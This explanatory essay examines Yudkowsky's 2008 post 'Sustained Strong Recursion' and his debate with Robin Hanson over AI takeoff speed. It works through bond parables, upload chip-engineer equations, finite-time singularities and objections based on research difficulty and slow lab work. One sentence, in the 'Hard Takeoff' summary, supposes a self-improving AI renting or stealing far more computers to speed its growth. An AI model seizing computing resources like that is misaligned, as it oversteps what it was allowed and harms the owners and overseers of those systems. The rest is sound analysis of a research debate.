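# Yudkowsky's "Sustained Strong Recursion": the growth curve of a mind that speeds its own improvement

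## What was the post meant to settle?

*Sustained Strong Recursion* is a short essay that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky published on the blog Overcoming Bias on 5 December 2008. It was part of a long public argument with Robin Hanson, a George Mason University economist who wrote for the same blog, about how quickly machines would pull ahead of people once machines could design better machines. The essay is about the word "recursion" in that argument, and the shape of a growth curve when the thing that grows also sets how fast it grows.

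Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued about the subject in June 2008, and their main exchange ran through November and December. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the posts with the two men's own comments below them.

### The claim in dispute

Yudkowsky expected that at some point an AI would "go FOOM", the debate's term for rising far beyond human ability within weeks or hours. Such an AI could soon deliver technology that would take humans decades. He also expected the rise to be local. His test case was whether "a brain in a box in a basement" could outpace all of human society.

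Hanson saw history as a short series of sudden jumps in the growth rate, which came with humans, farming and industry, and he thought another jump quite possible. By Yudkowsky's account, he expected it to bring an economy that doubles about once a month. But he doubted that one project could keep the gains from such a jump to itself. Yudkowsky summed up Hanson's picture as a large population of specialised AIs, none of them better than a person at everything, which trade knowledge and skills and advance together with their owners and suppliers. Yudkowsky added that he might be attacking a straw man, and that Hanson mostly expected uploads (human minds running as software) to arrive before any of this.

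There were two disagreements, one about speed and one about locality. Yudkowsky remarked that most critics objected to "fast" while Hanson objected to "local". The post of 5 December is almost entirely about speed, so it could have settled only part of the quarrel with Hanson.

### An old question about computers doing the research

The idea was more than forty years old by then. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than people at all such work would design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) put the idea into equations. In his model, money buys artificial computer scientists, more computer scientists make computing cheaper at a faster rate, and cheaper computing buys more of them. If each year's spending would buy the equivalent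 of a tenth of the human computer science community at the starting price, the equations reach infinity in about eleven years. He took this to mean that the equations fail before that point, and settled for a growth factor of at least 100.

Yudkowsky took up the question in 1996, in an essay called "Staring into the Singularity". He announced it on a mailing list as a demonstration of the "utter incomprehensibility" of beings smarter than humans (Yudkowsky, 1996, *Sites*). But he opened the essay with a more down-to-earth question, supposing that computing speed doubles every two years and asking "what happens when computer-based AIs are doing the research?" (quoted in Papworth, 2005, *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*).

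By December 2008 Yudkowsky was embarrassed by the slogan. He recalled it with a doubling time of eighteen months, credited it to "a different Eliezer Yudkowsky" and called it "horrifyingly naive". He thought better hardware was one of the least interesting things a self-improving AI could produce. He kept one point from the slogan, that the future contains a feedback loop which the past lacks.

### The seed AI argument

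He replaced the slogan with an argument about minds, which he made in "Recursive Self-Improvement" on 1 December and "Hard Takeoff" on 2 December. It concerns a seed AI, an AI that can improve its own design and so its ability to make further improvements. The argument hardly appears in the 5 December post, though people often associate it with that post.

Yudkowsky started by sorting the work that lies behind any solved problem into five levels. He admitted that the boundaries were partly arbitrary.

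| Level | What it covers | Its course in human history |
|---|---|---|
| Metacognitive | The process that builds the mind: natural selection for humans; programmers, and later the AI itself, for an AI | Roughly constant |
| Cognitive | The algorithms a mind thinks with, mostly invisible to their owner | A long rise, then roughly flat for ten thousand years |
| Metaknowledge | Discoveries about how to discover, such as science | Occasional large leaps |
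| Knowledge | Knowing how gravity works | Roughly exponential |
| Object | A particular task, such as building a bridge | Exponential or faster |

An AI asked to write a chess program, a task at the bottom of the table, just applies what it knows. But it might instead be asked to find a better algorithm than X for storing and retrieving memories, when it stores its own memories with X. If it finds one, it can install the new algorithm in its own code, and a slightly better mind then takes on the next job, including the next job of this kind. Work at the object level, at the bottom of the table, has then become work at the metacognitive level, at the top.

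Throughout human history, advances have often led to further advances without much changing the brain that made them. Farming fed specialists, who invented writing and science, and science helped people discover more. In June, Yudkowsky had compared this process to a search that leaps from island to island, where good islands tend to lie near better ones but "the jumper doesn't change its legs".

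To predict what would happen when a mind could speed its own improvement, Yudkowsky looked at history before and after the human brain evolved. Natural selection, pushing at a roughly constant rate, seems to have improved brains at a steady or slightly rising pace. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step before it, and the human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size. He therefore saw no sign that better brain designs became much harder to find up to the human level. Human brains, themselves roughly constant, then produced technology at an exponential pace or faster, though he conceded in a postscript that the exponential fits goods and resources better than knowledge, which nobody knows quite how to measure. He argued that if brains used their technology to improve brains, progress would be very unlikely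 to stay at a human pace.

Self-improvement need not be fast. A weak system uses up the few improvements it can find and stops, while a system above some threshold gets enough from each improvement to find several more. A gradual rise would need returns that diminish at exactly the right rate, which Yudkowsky called the "extremely narrow soft-takeoff keyhole". Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to something far more capable. He concluded that, from our point of view, a seed AI should either flatline or explode.

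Yudkowsky's model for the threshold was the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. The reaction depended on k, the average number of further fissions each fission causes. Fermi's pile ran at a k of 1.0006, and its neutron output doubled every two minutes. The reaction in a nearly identical pile with a k of 0.9994 would have died down. Yudkowsky granted that the analogy is loose, since a uranium atom splits the same way every time and an AI has to invent a new improvement each time.

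In "Hard Takeoff", Yudkowsky added ways for an AI to cross the threshold without being clever about its own design. He imagined an AI whose planned improvements would take fifty years, which then rents or steals far more computers. Even if ten thousand times the computing power made it only ten times faster, every later improvement would run on all the new machines. He expected the sharpest break when an AI became able to do AI theory as human researchers do it. He declined to predict a trajectory in numbers because there were so many possible jumps and bottlenecks.

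Yudkowsky's forecast had no numbers, but on 3 December he listed some outcomes that would count against it. One was an AI that does little to modify itself but rises smoothly, as its programmers improve it, to human level and then past the cleverest humans with no explosion. Another was a self-improving AI that climbs from stupidity to the level of a very smart person and stops there. He also named a loophole in his reasoning, that insightful design might meet diminishing returns where blind evolution had met accelerating ones. He thought the loophole was small, but it looks larger, because his evidence about the difficulty of improving minds comes from blind evolution, and a seed AI would improve itself by a different process.

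### Engelbart, EURISKO and a disputed word

Hanson had produced his main counterexample before any of these posts appeared. On 12 November he imagined a company called UberTool, which plans to improve a set of tools that help improve each other, and to keep the gains in-house until it can "take over the world". The next day he named Douglas Engelbart as the person who had come closest to trying this. Engelbart, best known for the computer mouse, proposed in 1962 to use computers to make people better at thinking, and so better at building computers. His team showed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand professionals in 1968. In the early 1970s he lost most of his funding and the team dispersed.

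Engelbart had seen early which tools would matter, and he had a skilled team working on a tighter loop than most. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are seldom enough, because good tools also need thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why a small team with a self-improving AI was a reasonable worry if UberTool was not.

Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's k fell far below 1. Word processing speeds up the visible part of writing, but not the hidden processes that come up with good sentences. If Engelbart overestimated by a factor of ten how much of a writer's labour goes into struggling with the typewriter, an expected gain of 20 percent shrinks to 2 percent. A small team also gets nearly all its technology from outside. If it makes only 1 percent of the progress it uses, a 50 percent gain in its own productivity adds half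 a percent to that progress. The mouse "doesn't run off and write better mice", as Yudkowsky put it, though the case would have been different if every click had added a point of IQ.

Yudkowsky's cleaner illustration is an optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster and that a programmer can run on its own code. If the first pass makes the compiler 20 percent faster, and the extra speed lets it find proportionally more optimizations on the next pass, the total gain rises to 24 percent, then 24.8, and never passes 25. This is a geometric series with k = 0.2, whose sum is 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25. The feedback loop therefore adds at most 5 percentage points to the initial gain.

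Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky believed that modern computers make an office worker only 10 percent more productive than one with the tools of 1950. Yudkowsky replied that office work was irrelevant, because gains compound only when they go into making better tools. That is a fair answer, but the 10 percent was a guess, as were the 20 and the 2. Nobody in the exchange had measured how much Engelbart's inventions helped him make better tools.

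EURISKO was a harder case for Yudkowsky because it rewrote parts of itself. Douglas Lenat built the program around heuristics, or rules of thumb, some of which could alter other heuristics and even themselves. It became champion of the war game Traveller without ever having played a human. Yudkowsky considered it more recursive than either humans or natural selection, but it still "ran out of steam". He thought its changes to itself were either blind or the product of simple rules. Because they were made without any understanding of why a heuristic worked, he argued, too few improvements led to others, even with Lenat pruning them. This fits Solomonoff's 1985 report, made while Lenat was still working on the program, that Lenat could not get it to devise good heuristics for itself. Hanson complained that Lenat had his own theory of the failure, which was behind his later project Cyc, and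 that Yudkowsky had given no reason to reject it. Yudkowsky replied by listing the titles of five of his old posts.

Yudkowsky's account was that Engelbart failed because his work was not recursive enough, and that EURISKO failed despite being more recursive than anything before it. Hanson questioned the usefulness of the word "recursive". He pointed out that many inventions widen the range of things people can usefully change, and that each addition makes room for further growth. "Why reserve that name only for changes to our mental architecture?" he asked. Yudkowsky replied that inventing agriculture and rewriting one's own source code are plainly different things, and that one has to admit this before arguing over whether they will behave alike. Hanson answered that almost anything can be described as wholly new or as another case of something familiar, and that what matters is which description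 helps.

Hanson had already tested this idea in June. If changes at the deeper levels speed history up, the largest accelerations should coincide with them. Hanson argued that they don't, because farming and industry raised growth rates about as much as the arrival of humans did. He also found it hard to believe that writing caused farming when so few farmers could write. Yudkowsky replied that he had been thinking about how fast designs improve, which population and output track poorly, and that it had not occurred to him to derive testable predictions of this sort. That distinction may be sound, but it left his ranking of levels with little support from the historical record, so Hanson had the stronger case in that exchange.

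By December "recursion" had two meanings. It could mean that a change reached the machinery of thought, or that enough of each gain came back to produce the next. Hanson could grant that Engelbart's loop was weak without granting that an AI's source code belongs in a class of its own. Yudkowsky opened his post of 5 December by admitting to a "sticking point" over the word, and he set aside the five levels. After a parable about reinvested interest, he returned to the question he had called naive four days earlier and imagined chip engineers who run on the chips they design. He did not think this realistic, or even very interesting, since it makes minds faster without making them any smarter. But in this case one can see the loop and write down what it does.

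## What does the post argue, and what takeoff curve follows?

### The friend who buys one bond

Yudkowsky starts by imagining a friend who earns $100,000 a year and spends all of it. After a talk about compound interest, the friend buys a ten-year bond for $10,000, which pays him $500 a year, and announces that he is now using the power of recursion. He did use past earnings to raise the rate at which he earns, but his total earnings after t years only go from 100,000t to 100,500t, a slightly steeper straight line. He spends the $500, and his later earnings don't increase what the bond pays.

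To get a different kind of curve, he has to reinvest the interest, then reinvest the interest on that, and keep going. Yudkowsky calls this change "recursification". It replaces a law of the form y = F(t), where the total depends on how much time has passed, with one of the form dy/dt = F(y), where the rate of growth depends on how much has piled up so far. His worked example in *Sustained Strong Recursion* is a holding of $100,000 in bonds at 5 percent, with 80 percent of the interest reinvested. The holding grows at 0.8 × 0.05 = 4 percent a year, so after t years it is worth $100,000 × e^(0.04t). That comes to about $739,000 after fifty years, while someone who spent all the interest would still have $100,000. (Yudkowsky's y is the friend's total earnings early in the parable and his bond holding at the end, but the slip does no harm.)

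In between, the friend haggles. He first offers to buy a $100 bond every year. Because the amount is fixed, he would still buy only $100 of bonds if he found $10,000, and the windfall would make no lasting difference to his earnings. If he instead invested half of any money he found, the $10,000 would put $5,000 into bonds and raise his income by $250 a year at 5 percent interest. He then offers to invest 0.1 percent of everything he earns, interest included. Yudkowsky accepts this as a real feedback loop, but an extremely weak one. At 5 percent interest, the friend's income would take about 14,000 years to double.

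The two adjectives in the title come from this discussion. A feedback loop is sustained if each gain feeds the next, and strong if changing the accumulated stock greatly changes the rate of growth. The 0.1 percent plan is sustained but weak, and the single bond is neither sustained nor strong. The windfall also provides a test that works beyond finance, which is to add to the stock from outside, hold everything else fixed, and see whether growth speeds up.

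The word "sustained" builds on a distinction Yudkowsky drew on 24 November in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*. In a cascade, one thing leads to a different thing, as farming led to writing. In a cycle, a process's output becomes its input and the same step repeats. Newton's calculus made a huge range of problems easier, but nobody could repeat what Newton did to get a second calculus twice as powerful. Reinvested interest is a pure cycle because every dollar works the same way. Yudkowsky had already conceded that improvements to an AI are not interchangeable like dollars, so the parable illustrates what a strong loop does without showing that an AI would have one.

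### Engineers who use computers

Yudkowsky compared the self-optimising compiler to the friend with one bond, because it speeds itself up only once. An ordinary compiler on a computer ten times as fast would finish sooner, produce the same code and stop.

The next case is Moore's Law, the rule of thumb that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every eighteen months. Yudkowsky used the name loosely, for exponential trends in computing generally. He considered the law "a red herring" for predicting when AI would arrive, and he had no opinion on how long it would last. He chose it because a commenter, Tim Tyler, had argued that Moore's Law must already be recursive, since chip engineers use computers to design chips.

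To test this, Yudkowsky imagined Intel's engineers working with computers from 1998, or with computers from 2018 sealed in black boxes. They could run programs on the sealed machines but learn nothing about how to build them. Either case would change their computing power by a factor of about 100, which is ten years of doubling every eighteen months. If chip design depended heavily on computing power, the engineers with the 2018 machines might double chip performance every 1.8 months until they caught up. Those with the 1998 machines might add only as many transistors a year as Intel added in 1998.

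Yudkowsky thought both of these answers were "way off base". He guessed that the doubling time would change by about a month, to seventeen months with the better computers or nineteen with the worse ones. On that guess, a hundredfold increase in computing power speeds up progress by about 6 percent. He reasoned that computing power was not limiting the engineers' progress, and that Intel probably spent much less on it than on salaries and factories. But he had never worked at Intel, and he invited corrections from anyone who had. A former Intel employee responded with a much higher estimate of the effect.

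In the comments, Yudkowsky explained that he used "recursive" for a difference between two versions of a system, so he did not want to ask whether Intel "is recursive". If worse computers would cripple Intel, then feedback from chips to chip design might be the reason Moore's Law is exponential. If they would hardly matter, the exponential needs another explanation, and he suggested that customers might respond to percentage improvements, in which case Intel would spend whatever it took to deliver a certain percentage and no more.

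### Engineers who run on computers

Yudkowsky then changed one thing. The engineers are now uploads, and they run on the chips that their own factories make.

This scenario rests on several assumptions. Everyone else is an upload too, so the chip market and investment in factories speed up along with the research. Robots improve on the same curve, so the engineers can act and sense as fast as they think. Chip technology has not yet reached its physical limits. If chips gain power by doing more in parallel rather than by running each step faster, the uploads can still use it, because brains are highly parallel and the uploads are not yet running on fully parallel machines. Yudkowsky described this as taking today's economy "in a fully naive fashion" and running it on its own products.

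In the ordinary world, leaving out constants, computer speed s grows exponentially with time:

s = R(t) = e^t

The research curve, R, converts time spent on research into computer speed. Chips might improve with calendar time, whatever the researchers are doing, or with subjective time, the time researchers spend thinking, building and experimenting. The historical record can't show which, because human brains have always run at the same speed and so the two measures have always matched. Yudkowsky preferred subjective time because research causes chips to improve and the mere passage of time does not. The whole model depends on this assumption, which he supported with common sense about causes rather than with data.

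Let y be the subjective time that has passed. An upload on a computer of speed s lives through s years in each calendar year, so dy/dt = s. The speed in turn depends on the research done so far, so s = R(y). Putting the two together gives

dy/dt = R(y) = e^y

To solve this, move everything with y in it to one side, which gives e^(−y) dy = dt. Integrating both sides gives e^(−y) = C − t, where C is a constant set by the starting point, and so

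y = −ln(C − t)

The speed is s = e^y = 1/(C − t). As t approaches the definite date C, both speed and subjective time go to infinity. This is called a finite-time singularity.

The roboticist Hans Moravec had written down this equation nine years earlier in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), with "world knowledge" W in place of subjective time. He assumed that each addition to knowledge multiplies computer speed, so V = e^W. Humans working at a steady pace add knowledge at a constant rate, which gives the usual Moore's Law. If computers do all the work, then dW/dt = V, and the speed is −1/t, which reaches infinity when t rises to zero. If humans and computers work side by side, the curve begins as an ordinary exponential but still ends in a singularity. Moravec thought the link between knowledge and speed was "surely too optimistic", since new knowledge often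 makes old knowledge obsolete, but he found that a somewhat weaker link still led to infinity.

### The curve with dates on it

Yudkowsky left out the constants, so his solution has no dates. The figures below are not his, but they follow from putting the doubling time of eighteen subjective months back into his equation. The uploads start at human speed, and after t calendar months they run at 1/(1 − t/26.0) times that speed, where 26.0 is 18 divided by the natural logarithm of 2.

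| Speed (human = 1) | Subjective years of research | Calendar months, by the equation | Calendar months, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 13.0 | 18.0 |
| 4 | 3 | 19.5 | 27.0 |
| 8 | 4.5 | 22.7 | 31.5 |
| 64 | 9 | 25.6 | 35.4 |
| Infinite | Infinite | 26.0 | 36.0 |

The last column follows Yudkowsky's verbal description, in which speeds double after eighteen months, then after another nine, then after another four and a half, and so on, reaching infinity at 36 months. His equation gives a somewhat different curve. In the description, the engineers keep their old chips until the next doubling is complete, but in the equation they use every small improvement as soon as it exists. The first doubling therefore takes thirteen months instead of eighteen, and speed reaches infinity ten months earlier.

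The curve rises slowly for most of this period. The first doubling takes half of the 26 months. Engineers with biological brains would have made their chips 2.7 times as fast by the end of the same period. Almost all of the uploads' speedup comes in the last few weeks. Once they reach 64 times their starting speed, the equation goes to infinity in twelve more days. By the uploads' own clocks, chip speeds would still double every eighteen months, as they always had, while the planets would seem to slow down.

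The push test gives a very different answer here from the one Yudkowsky guessed for Intel. He imagined giving the uploads chips from six doublings ahead without any knowledge of how to make them. Research then runs 64 times faster by the calendar. If the uploads receive the chips at the start, they need nine subjective years, or 51 calendar days, to learn to make such chips themselves, and the equation reaches infinity twelve days later. The chips therefore shorten the time to infinity from 26 months to about nine weeks. In Yudkowsky's terms, the loop is both sustained and strong.

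Yudkowsky's method was to take whatever future one expects for Moore's Law in the ordinary world, call it R, and apply dy/dt = R(y). R does not have to stay exponential. He supposed that, in a world without uploads, chips would stop improving in 2020 and start again after a breakthrough in 2030. The uploads would stall after the same amount of research and would also need ten years to resume progress, but these would be subjective years. At 64 times human speed, ten subjective years last about 57 days. If the uploads began at 2008 speeds, twelve years of doublings would have made them 256 times faster by their own 2020, and the pause would last about two weeks. He allowed that progress might later slow further and finally stop.

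The recipe depends heavily on the assumption about robots. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) proved that a feedback loop that advances in separate steps, such as generations of chips, can reach infinity in finite time only if the steps shorten towards zero fast enough, however large the gain from each step. Yudkowsky's steps of eighteen months, nine months and so on meet this condition. But if each generation also needed one calendar month in the factory that no computer could shorten, the uploads' speed would end up doubling about once a month, which is extremely fast but only exponential. Yudkowsky wrote that if machinery is the bottleneck, one should replace R with a curve for the progress of sensors and manipulators and solve the equation again.

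### Other growth laws

Hanson asked in the comments whether "adding a recursion" meant adding one more power to the growth equation. Yudkowsky answered that it meant taking any F and changing y = F(t) to dy/dt = F(y). Recursion in this sense does not always lead to infinity, because the outcome depends on F. In the table, y₀ is the starting value of y.

| F(y) | Solution of dy/dt = F(y) | Growth |
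|---|---|---|
| A constant, A | y₀ + At | Linear |
| √y | (√y₀ + t/2)² | Quadratic |
| y | y₀e^t | Exponential |
| y² | y₀/(1 − y₀t) | Infinite at t = 1/y₀ |
| e^y | −ln(C − t), with C = e^(−y₀) | Infinite at t = C |

The friend who spends his interest is in the first row, and the friend who reinvests it is in the third. The uploads are in the last row if we measure their subjective time, but in the row above if we measure their speed, because s = e^y gives ds/dt = s².

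The dividing line lies just above the third row. In a second note, *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) worked out what happens when F is y raised to a power slightly greater than 1. If y starts at 1, the curve reaches infinity at t = 10 for a power of 1.1 and at t = 100 for a power of 1.01. The singularity moves later as the power approaches 1, and vanishes only at 1. Each small gain dy takes a time of dy/F(y), and Ord's general rule is that the curve has a singularity if these times have a finite sum as y goes to infinity. A few functions, such as F(y) = y log y, give growth that is faster than any exponential but never reaches infinity in finite time.

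Yudkowsky warned in the comments that most AIs would not "hockey-stick", and he was right that sublinear returns give growth slower than an exponential. But he also wrote that with sublinear returns "the recursified version will be slower than the original", which is wrong in the long run. For example, if the original is y = √t, it reaches 10 at t = 100. The recursive version, started near zero, is y = t²/4. It lags behind until t is about 2.5, but reaches 2,500 by t = 100. With the logarithm, one of Yudkowsky's own examples, the recursive version also overtakes the original as long as y starts above 1. In general, if F stays above some fixed positive number, the recursive curve rises at least as fast as a straight line, which eventually overtakes any sublinear curve.

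### Infinity, and smarter minds

Yudkowsky did not believe his curve would reach infinity. Infinite computation in a finite time would require physical laws of a different character from the known ones, so R has to bend somewhere. Other writers on these models agree but do not reject the models for it. Anders Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, compared them to theories of gravity, which also contain infinities but work well away from them. He advised judging a growth model by how well it fits the part of the curve before the infinity. There is no data on uploads to fit yet. Still, by the numbers above, much can happen before the curve has to bend, since a limit at a million times human speed would be twenty doublings away.

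Yudkowsky had other reasons to call the scenario "not the tiniest bit realistic". As computing got cheaper, people would make more uploads as well as faster ones, the kind of effect Hanson studied. Some would pay extra to run their researchers at double speed. He also had no explanation for how a whole civilisation could move into its computers while everything else stayed the same.

Yudkowsky's main reservation was that a model of faster minds "dodges the really difficult and interesting part of the problem". A chimpanzee has about a quarter of the human cranial capacity, but it cannot do in four years what a person does in one. Ten thousand researchers cannot do in one year what a hundred can do in a century. He concluded that greater speed, larger brains, more minds and better design have different effects, and that a result about one does not carry over to the others.

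David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, later called the process of faster machines designing faster machines a "speed explosion", to distinguish it from Good's intelligence explosion. Either could happen without the other, but Chalmers thought they would work well together. If every two subjective years the machines produced successors twice as fast and 10 percent more intelligent, and this could go on forever, both speed and intelligence would pass every finite level within four calendar years. Each doubling of speed halves the calendar time the next generation takes, so an endless series of 10 percent gains in intelligence fits into those four years.

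In a post of 9 December, Yudkowsky returned to his old question about computers doing the research and presented it as a version of the recursion argument short enough for a T-shirt. He added that he would not find the slogan compelling if it were the whole argument. He expected somebody in the uploads' world to try "hacking the uploads for increased intelligence", and those uploads to then hack themselves further, but he wrote no equation for this process.

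## Do the objections defeat the argument?

### What counts as a strong loop

In the comments under *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Hanson offered Yudkowsky two definitions of "recursive". If it means that growth accelerates, it is an open question whether engineers who speed up their own research are recursive. If it means a loop in which each kind of growth helps the next, such loops are common, and whether any given one accelerates is still open. Hanson had listed some the day before in "Beware Hockey-Stick Plans". Cheaper transport, for instance, lets firms serve larger regions and specialise more, and some of the specialists improve transport. Even writers who take an AI explosion seriously accept that such loops are common. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of better chips, which run better tools for designing chips.

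Yudkowsky rejected both definitions and kept his own, which was the change from growth driven by time to growth driven by past output. Hanson objected that such a change is all or nothing, so Engelbart could hardly have been "not recursive enough". Yudkowsky replied, using his bond parable, that Engelbart's inventions were like a bond with a low coupon because they yielded little further engineering skill. In his last comment, Hanson said he still didn't know what separates a "tremendous" effect from a "fractional" one, except perhaps in a very simple model.

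Hanson was right about that. Yudkowsky's push test measures how much faster growth becomes after someone adds to the stock. But growth accelerates only if this effect outweighs the added difficulty that each gain creates for the next one. Yudkowsky did not measure that difficulty, so his definition is clear and coherent but can't identify which real systems will accelerate.

### The factors left out

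In "Wrapping Up", on 7 December, Hanson argued that dozens of things develop together in a real economy and many of them speed each other up, yet the total usually grows exponentially, with rare jumps to a faster rate. A model that includes only two factors that help each other, and leaves out everything else, including diminishing returns, can easily go to infinity. He had already compared such models to start-up business plans in which sales suddenly shoot up. Explosive cases may make up half of an abstract space of models, but very few million-dollar investments have ever earned billions.

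Yudkowsky replied that a few companies do grow like this, so no universal law prevents it. He added that much of what holds human economies back, such as poor incentives and the difficulty of running large organisations, would not affect a single mind. Hanson answered that a more basic cause of diminishing returns is that people make the easiest improvements first.

Hanson's own model, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, starts with a textbook equation in which output depends on technology, labour, computers and other capital. He then lets computers do human work once they are cheap enough. World output grows exponentially both before and after this change, but with his numbers the rate rises from 4.3 percent a year to 45 percent, so the economy doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. Growth jumps because machine workers can multiply as fast as demand for them, while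 the price of computers halves every two years.

Growth in Hanson's model is exponential because he chose assumptions that make it so. He assumed that doubling all the inputs would less than double output, "to avoid super-exponential growth". In his main version he also fixed the rates at which technology improves and computers get cheaper. He then tried a variant in which both rates depend on experience gained through production. Human labour starts with a weight of 0.25 in this variant. If the weight falls to 0.241 as machines take over some of the work, the economy's doubling time drops from 16 years to 13 months. At 0.24 there is no steady growth rate, and growth keeps accelerating. Hanson kept to the fixed rates for the rest of the paper, to remain conservative.

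That variant could have helped Yudkowsky. But in "True Sources of Disagreement", on 8 December, he described Hanson's world as one where Moore's Law comes from outside the model, and Hanson had to remind him of the learning version. Yudkowsky mainly complained that the workers in the model were black boxes, like humans but cheaper, and never faster or smarter. He thought experience supported the assumptions of his own upload model at least as well as it supported Hanson's. Hanson replied that thousands of specialists had spent decades testing models of economic growth. He had also explained that economists' simplest models treat labour as a single quantity that covers both how fast people think and how many there are.

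Yudkowsky had a good answer to this last point. A chip a hundred times faster can run the same researchers a hundred times as fast, or a hundred times as many researchers, or some mixture. Whoever owns the chips will choose the mixture that gets the most research done, so the gain must be at least as large as from speed alone. His answer works as long as research needs nothing except chips.

The upload model leaves out too much to be a forecast, as Yudkowsky said. But Hanson did not show that the missing factors would make growth exponential again. His model assumes that they would, and a small change in one weight undoes that result. Economists had tested the parts of his model on human economies, but nobody had tested either model on an economy with machine workers.

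### What an Intel engineer knew

Yudkowsky had guessed that computers from ten years ahead would speed up Intel's progress by only about 6 percent. A commenter named Jed, who had worked at Intel, disagreed and wrote that progress rose with computing power, probably almost linearly. The slowest signal paths on a chip limit its speed, and engineers find them by simulating the physics, so a better simulation lets them design closer to the limit. Large clusters of slower machines were a poor substitute for faster ones, because few people could write software that ran well on them.

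When Yudkowsky asked for a rough figure, Jed guessed that design cycles would run hundreds of times faster with computers from ten years in the future. Yudkowsky had dismissed a similar claim from another commenter, but he thanked Jed and wrote that he'd had "no idea" Intel depended so heavily on physics simulations.

Jed's guess covered only chip design. The number of transistors that fit on a chip depends on the manufacturing process, and Jed assumed, "very conservatively", that faster computers would not speed up work on the process at all. Much of that work consists of physical experiments. Moore's Law in the strict sense is about the number of transistors, so Yudkowsky's small number could still be roughly right for it, even though he was wrong to think that computing power hardly mattered. The evidence is also thin, because it comes from one former employee thinking out loud.

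Jed also remarked, more importantly for the argument, that design cycles had stayed about the same length while chips became hundreds of times more complex. Each generation of computers was just powerful enough to design the next one in the usual time. By Yudkowsky's push test, then, chip design was part of a strong loop, yet that loop had produced ordinary exponential growth, as Hanson said such loops usually do. So Tim Tyler, the commenter Yudkowsky had called his strawman, had a better case than Yudkowsky allowed.

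Jed's objection also applies to the uploaded engineers. Suppose chips have become 64 times as fast. Biological engineers would now have computers 64 times as fast, relative to their own thinking, as the ones they started with. The uploads run on the same chips, so their thinking has sped up by the same factor, and their computers seem no faster to them than on the first day. But the chips they have to simulate are far more complex. Yudkowsky's equation assumes that an hour of an upload's subjective time achieves as much as an hour of a biological engineer's time at the same stage. This holds only if the speed of the engineers' tools hardly matters, which Jed disputed.

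If the simulations for each generation keep taking the same number of calendar weeks, faster engineers will have to wait for them. They could run more machines at once, if they can write the software. The time they spend thinking would still shrink, which has never happened to biological engineers. Running on computers is therefore still different from using them, though the difference is smaller than the equation implies.

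### Each doubling takes more research

Chip engineers also face harder problems over time. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimated that doubling the density of transistors takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They divided total research spending by semiconductor firms and equipment makers by the wages of skilled workers to get an effective number of researchers. From 1971 to 2014 this number grew by 6.8 percent a year, while density grew by a steady 35 percent a year, which is a doubling every two years when compounded continuously.

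Bloom and colleagues did not study uploads, but their rates can go into Yudkowsky's model, with density standing in for speed. If research did not get harder, a fixed number of uploads would reach infinite speed after 1/0.35 years, or about 2.9 years. (The earlier figure of 26 months assumed a doubling every 18 months.) In fact, each doubling has needed about 14 percent more research than the one before. The research needed for a given percentage gain therefore rises roughly as s^0.19, where s is speed and 0.19 is 6.8 divided by 35. The uploads do research at a rate proportional to s, which gives

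ds/dt = 0.35 × s × s/s^0.19 = 0.35 × s^1.81

This curve reaches infinity after about 3.5 years, so the rising difficulty of research delays the uploads by about eight months. Bloom and colleagues also tried other ways of counting the research. The last two columns of the table show the same calculation for each of them.

| Research counted | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | Extra research per doubling | Years to infinity |
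|---|---|---|---|
| No rise in difficulty | None | None | 2.9 |
| Narrow measure | 8-fold | 10% | 3.3 |
| Main measure | 18-fold | 14% | 3.5 |
| Broad measure | 26-fold | 16% | 3.6 |
| Intel alone | 347-fold | 31% | 4.7 |

The singularity disappears only if each doubling of speed needs at least twice as much research as the last. If it needs exactly twice as much, the uploads think twice as fast but have twice as much to do, so each doubling takes as long as the one before and growth is exponential. If it needs more, growth is slower than exponential. In this model, that threshold is a clear dividing line of the kind Hanson asked for, and even the figure for Intel alone is far from it.

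The true delay could be shorter. Some of the extra researchers may have duplicated each other's work, in which case the difficulty of finding ideas has grown more slowly than the spending suggests. Uploads who gain speed without gaining numbers would not create this extra duplication. Halving the 6.8 percent, an adjustment that Bloom and colleagues call extreme, reduces the delay to 3.2 years. But the calculation also makes the much larger assumption that everything the research money paid for, including laboratories and equipment, speeds up too.

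### Work that stays slow

If 10 percent of an 18-month cycle is work that no computer can speed up, the next doubling takes 16.2/s + 1.8 months, where s is the uploads' current speed. A doubling never takes less than 1.8 months, so growth ends up exponential and there is no singularity. At 64 times human speed, an upload would experience almost ten years while waiting for 1.8 months of laboratory work.

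The uploads would still get very fast. If they replace their chips after each doubling, they reach 64 times human speed after about 43 months, compared with 35 months if the whole cycle speeds up. In the next two years they would pass half a million times human speed, since a doubling every 1.8 months is roughly a hundredfold increase per year. The result depends mostly on the slow share. If half of the cycle stayed slow, doublings would never take less than nine months, half the time they take under ordinary Moore's Law. Nobody in the exchange estimated the slow share, though Jed's remark about physical experiments suggests it was not small.

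The post avoids this problem by assuming that robots and sensors improve as fast as chips, but slower improvement would be enough. If the slow part of the cycle became a tenth shorter with each doubling, all the slow parts would add up to 18 months, and the uploads would again reach infinity, after about 50 months. The slow part would still have to keep shrinking towards zero, as Ord's condition requires. He finds that singularities are harder to reach than recent economic models suggest.

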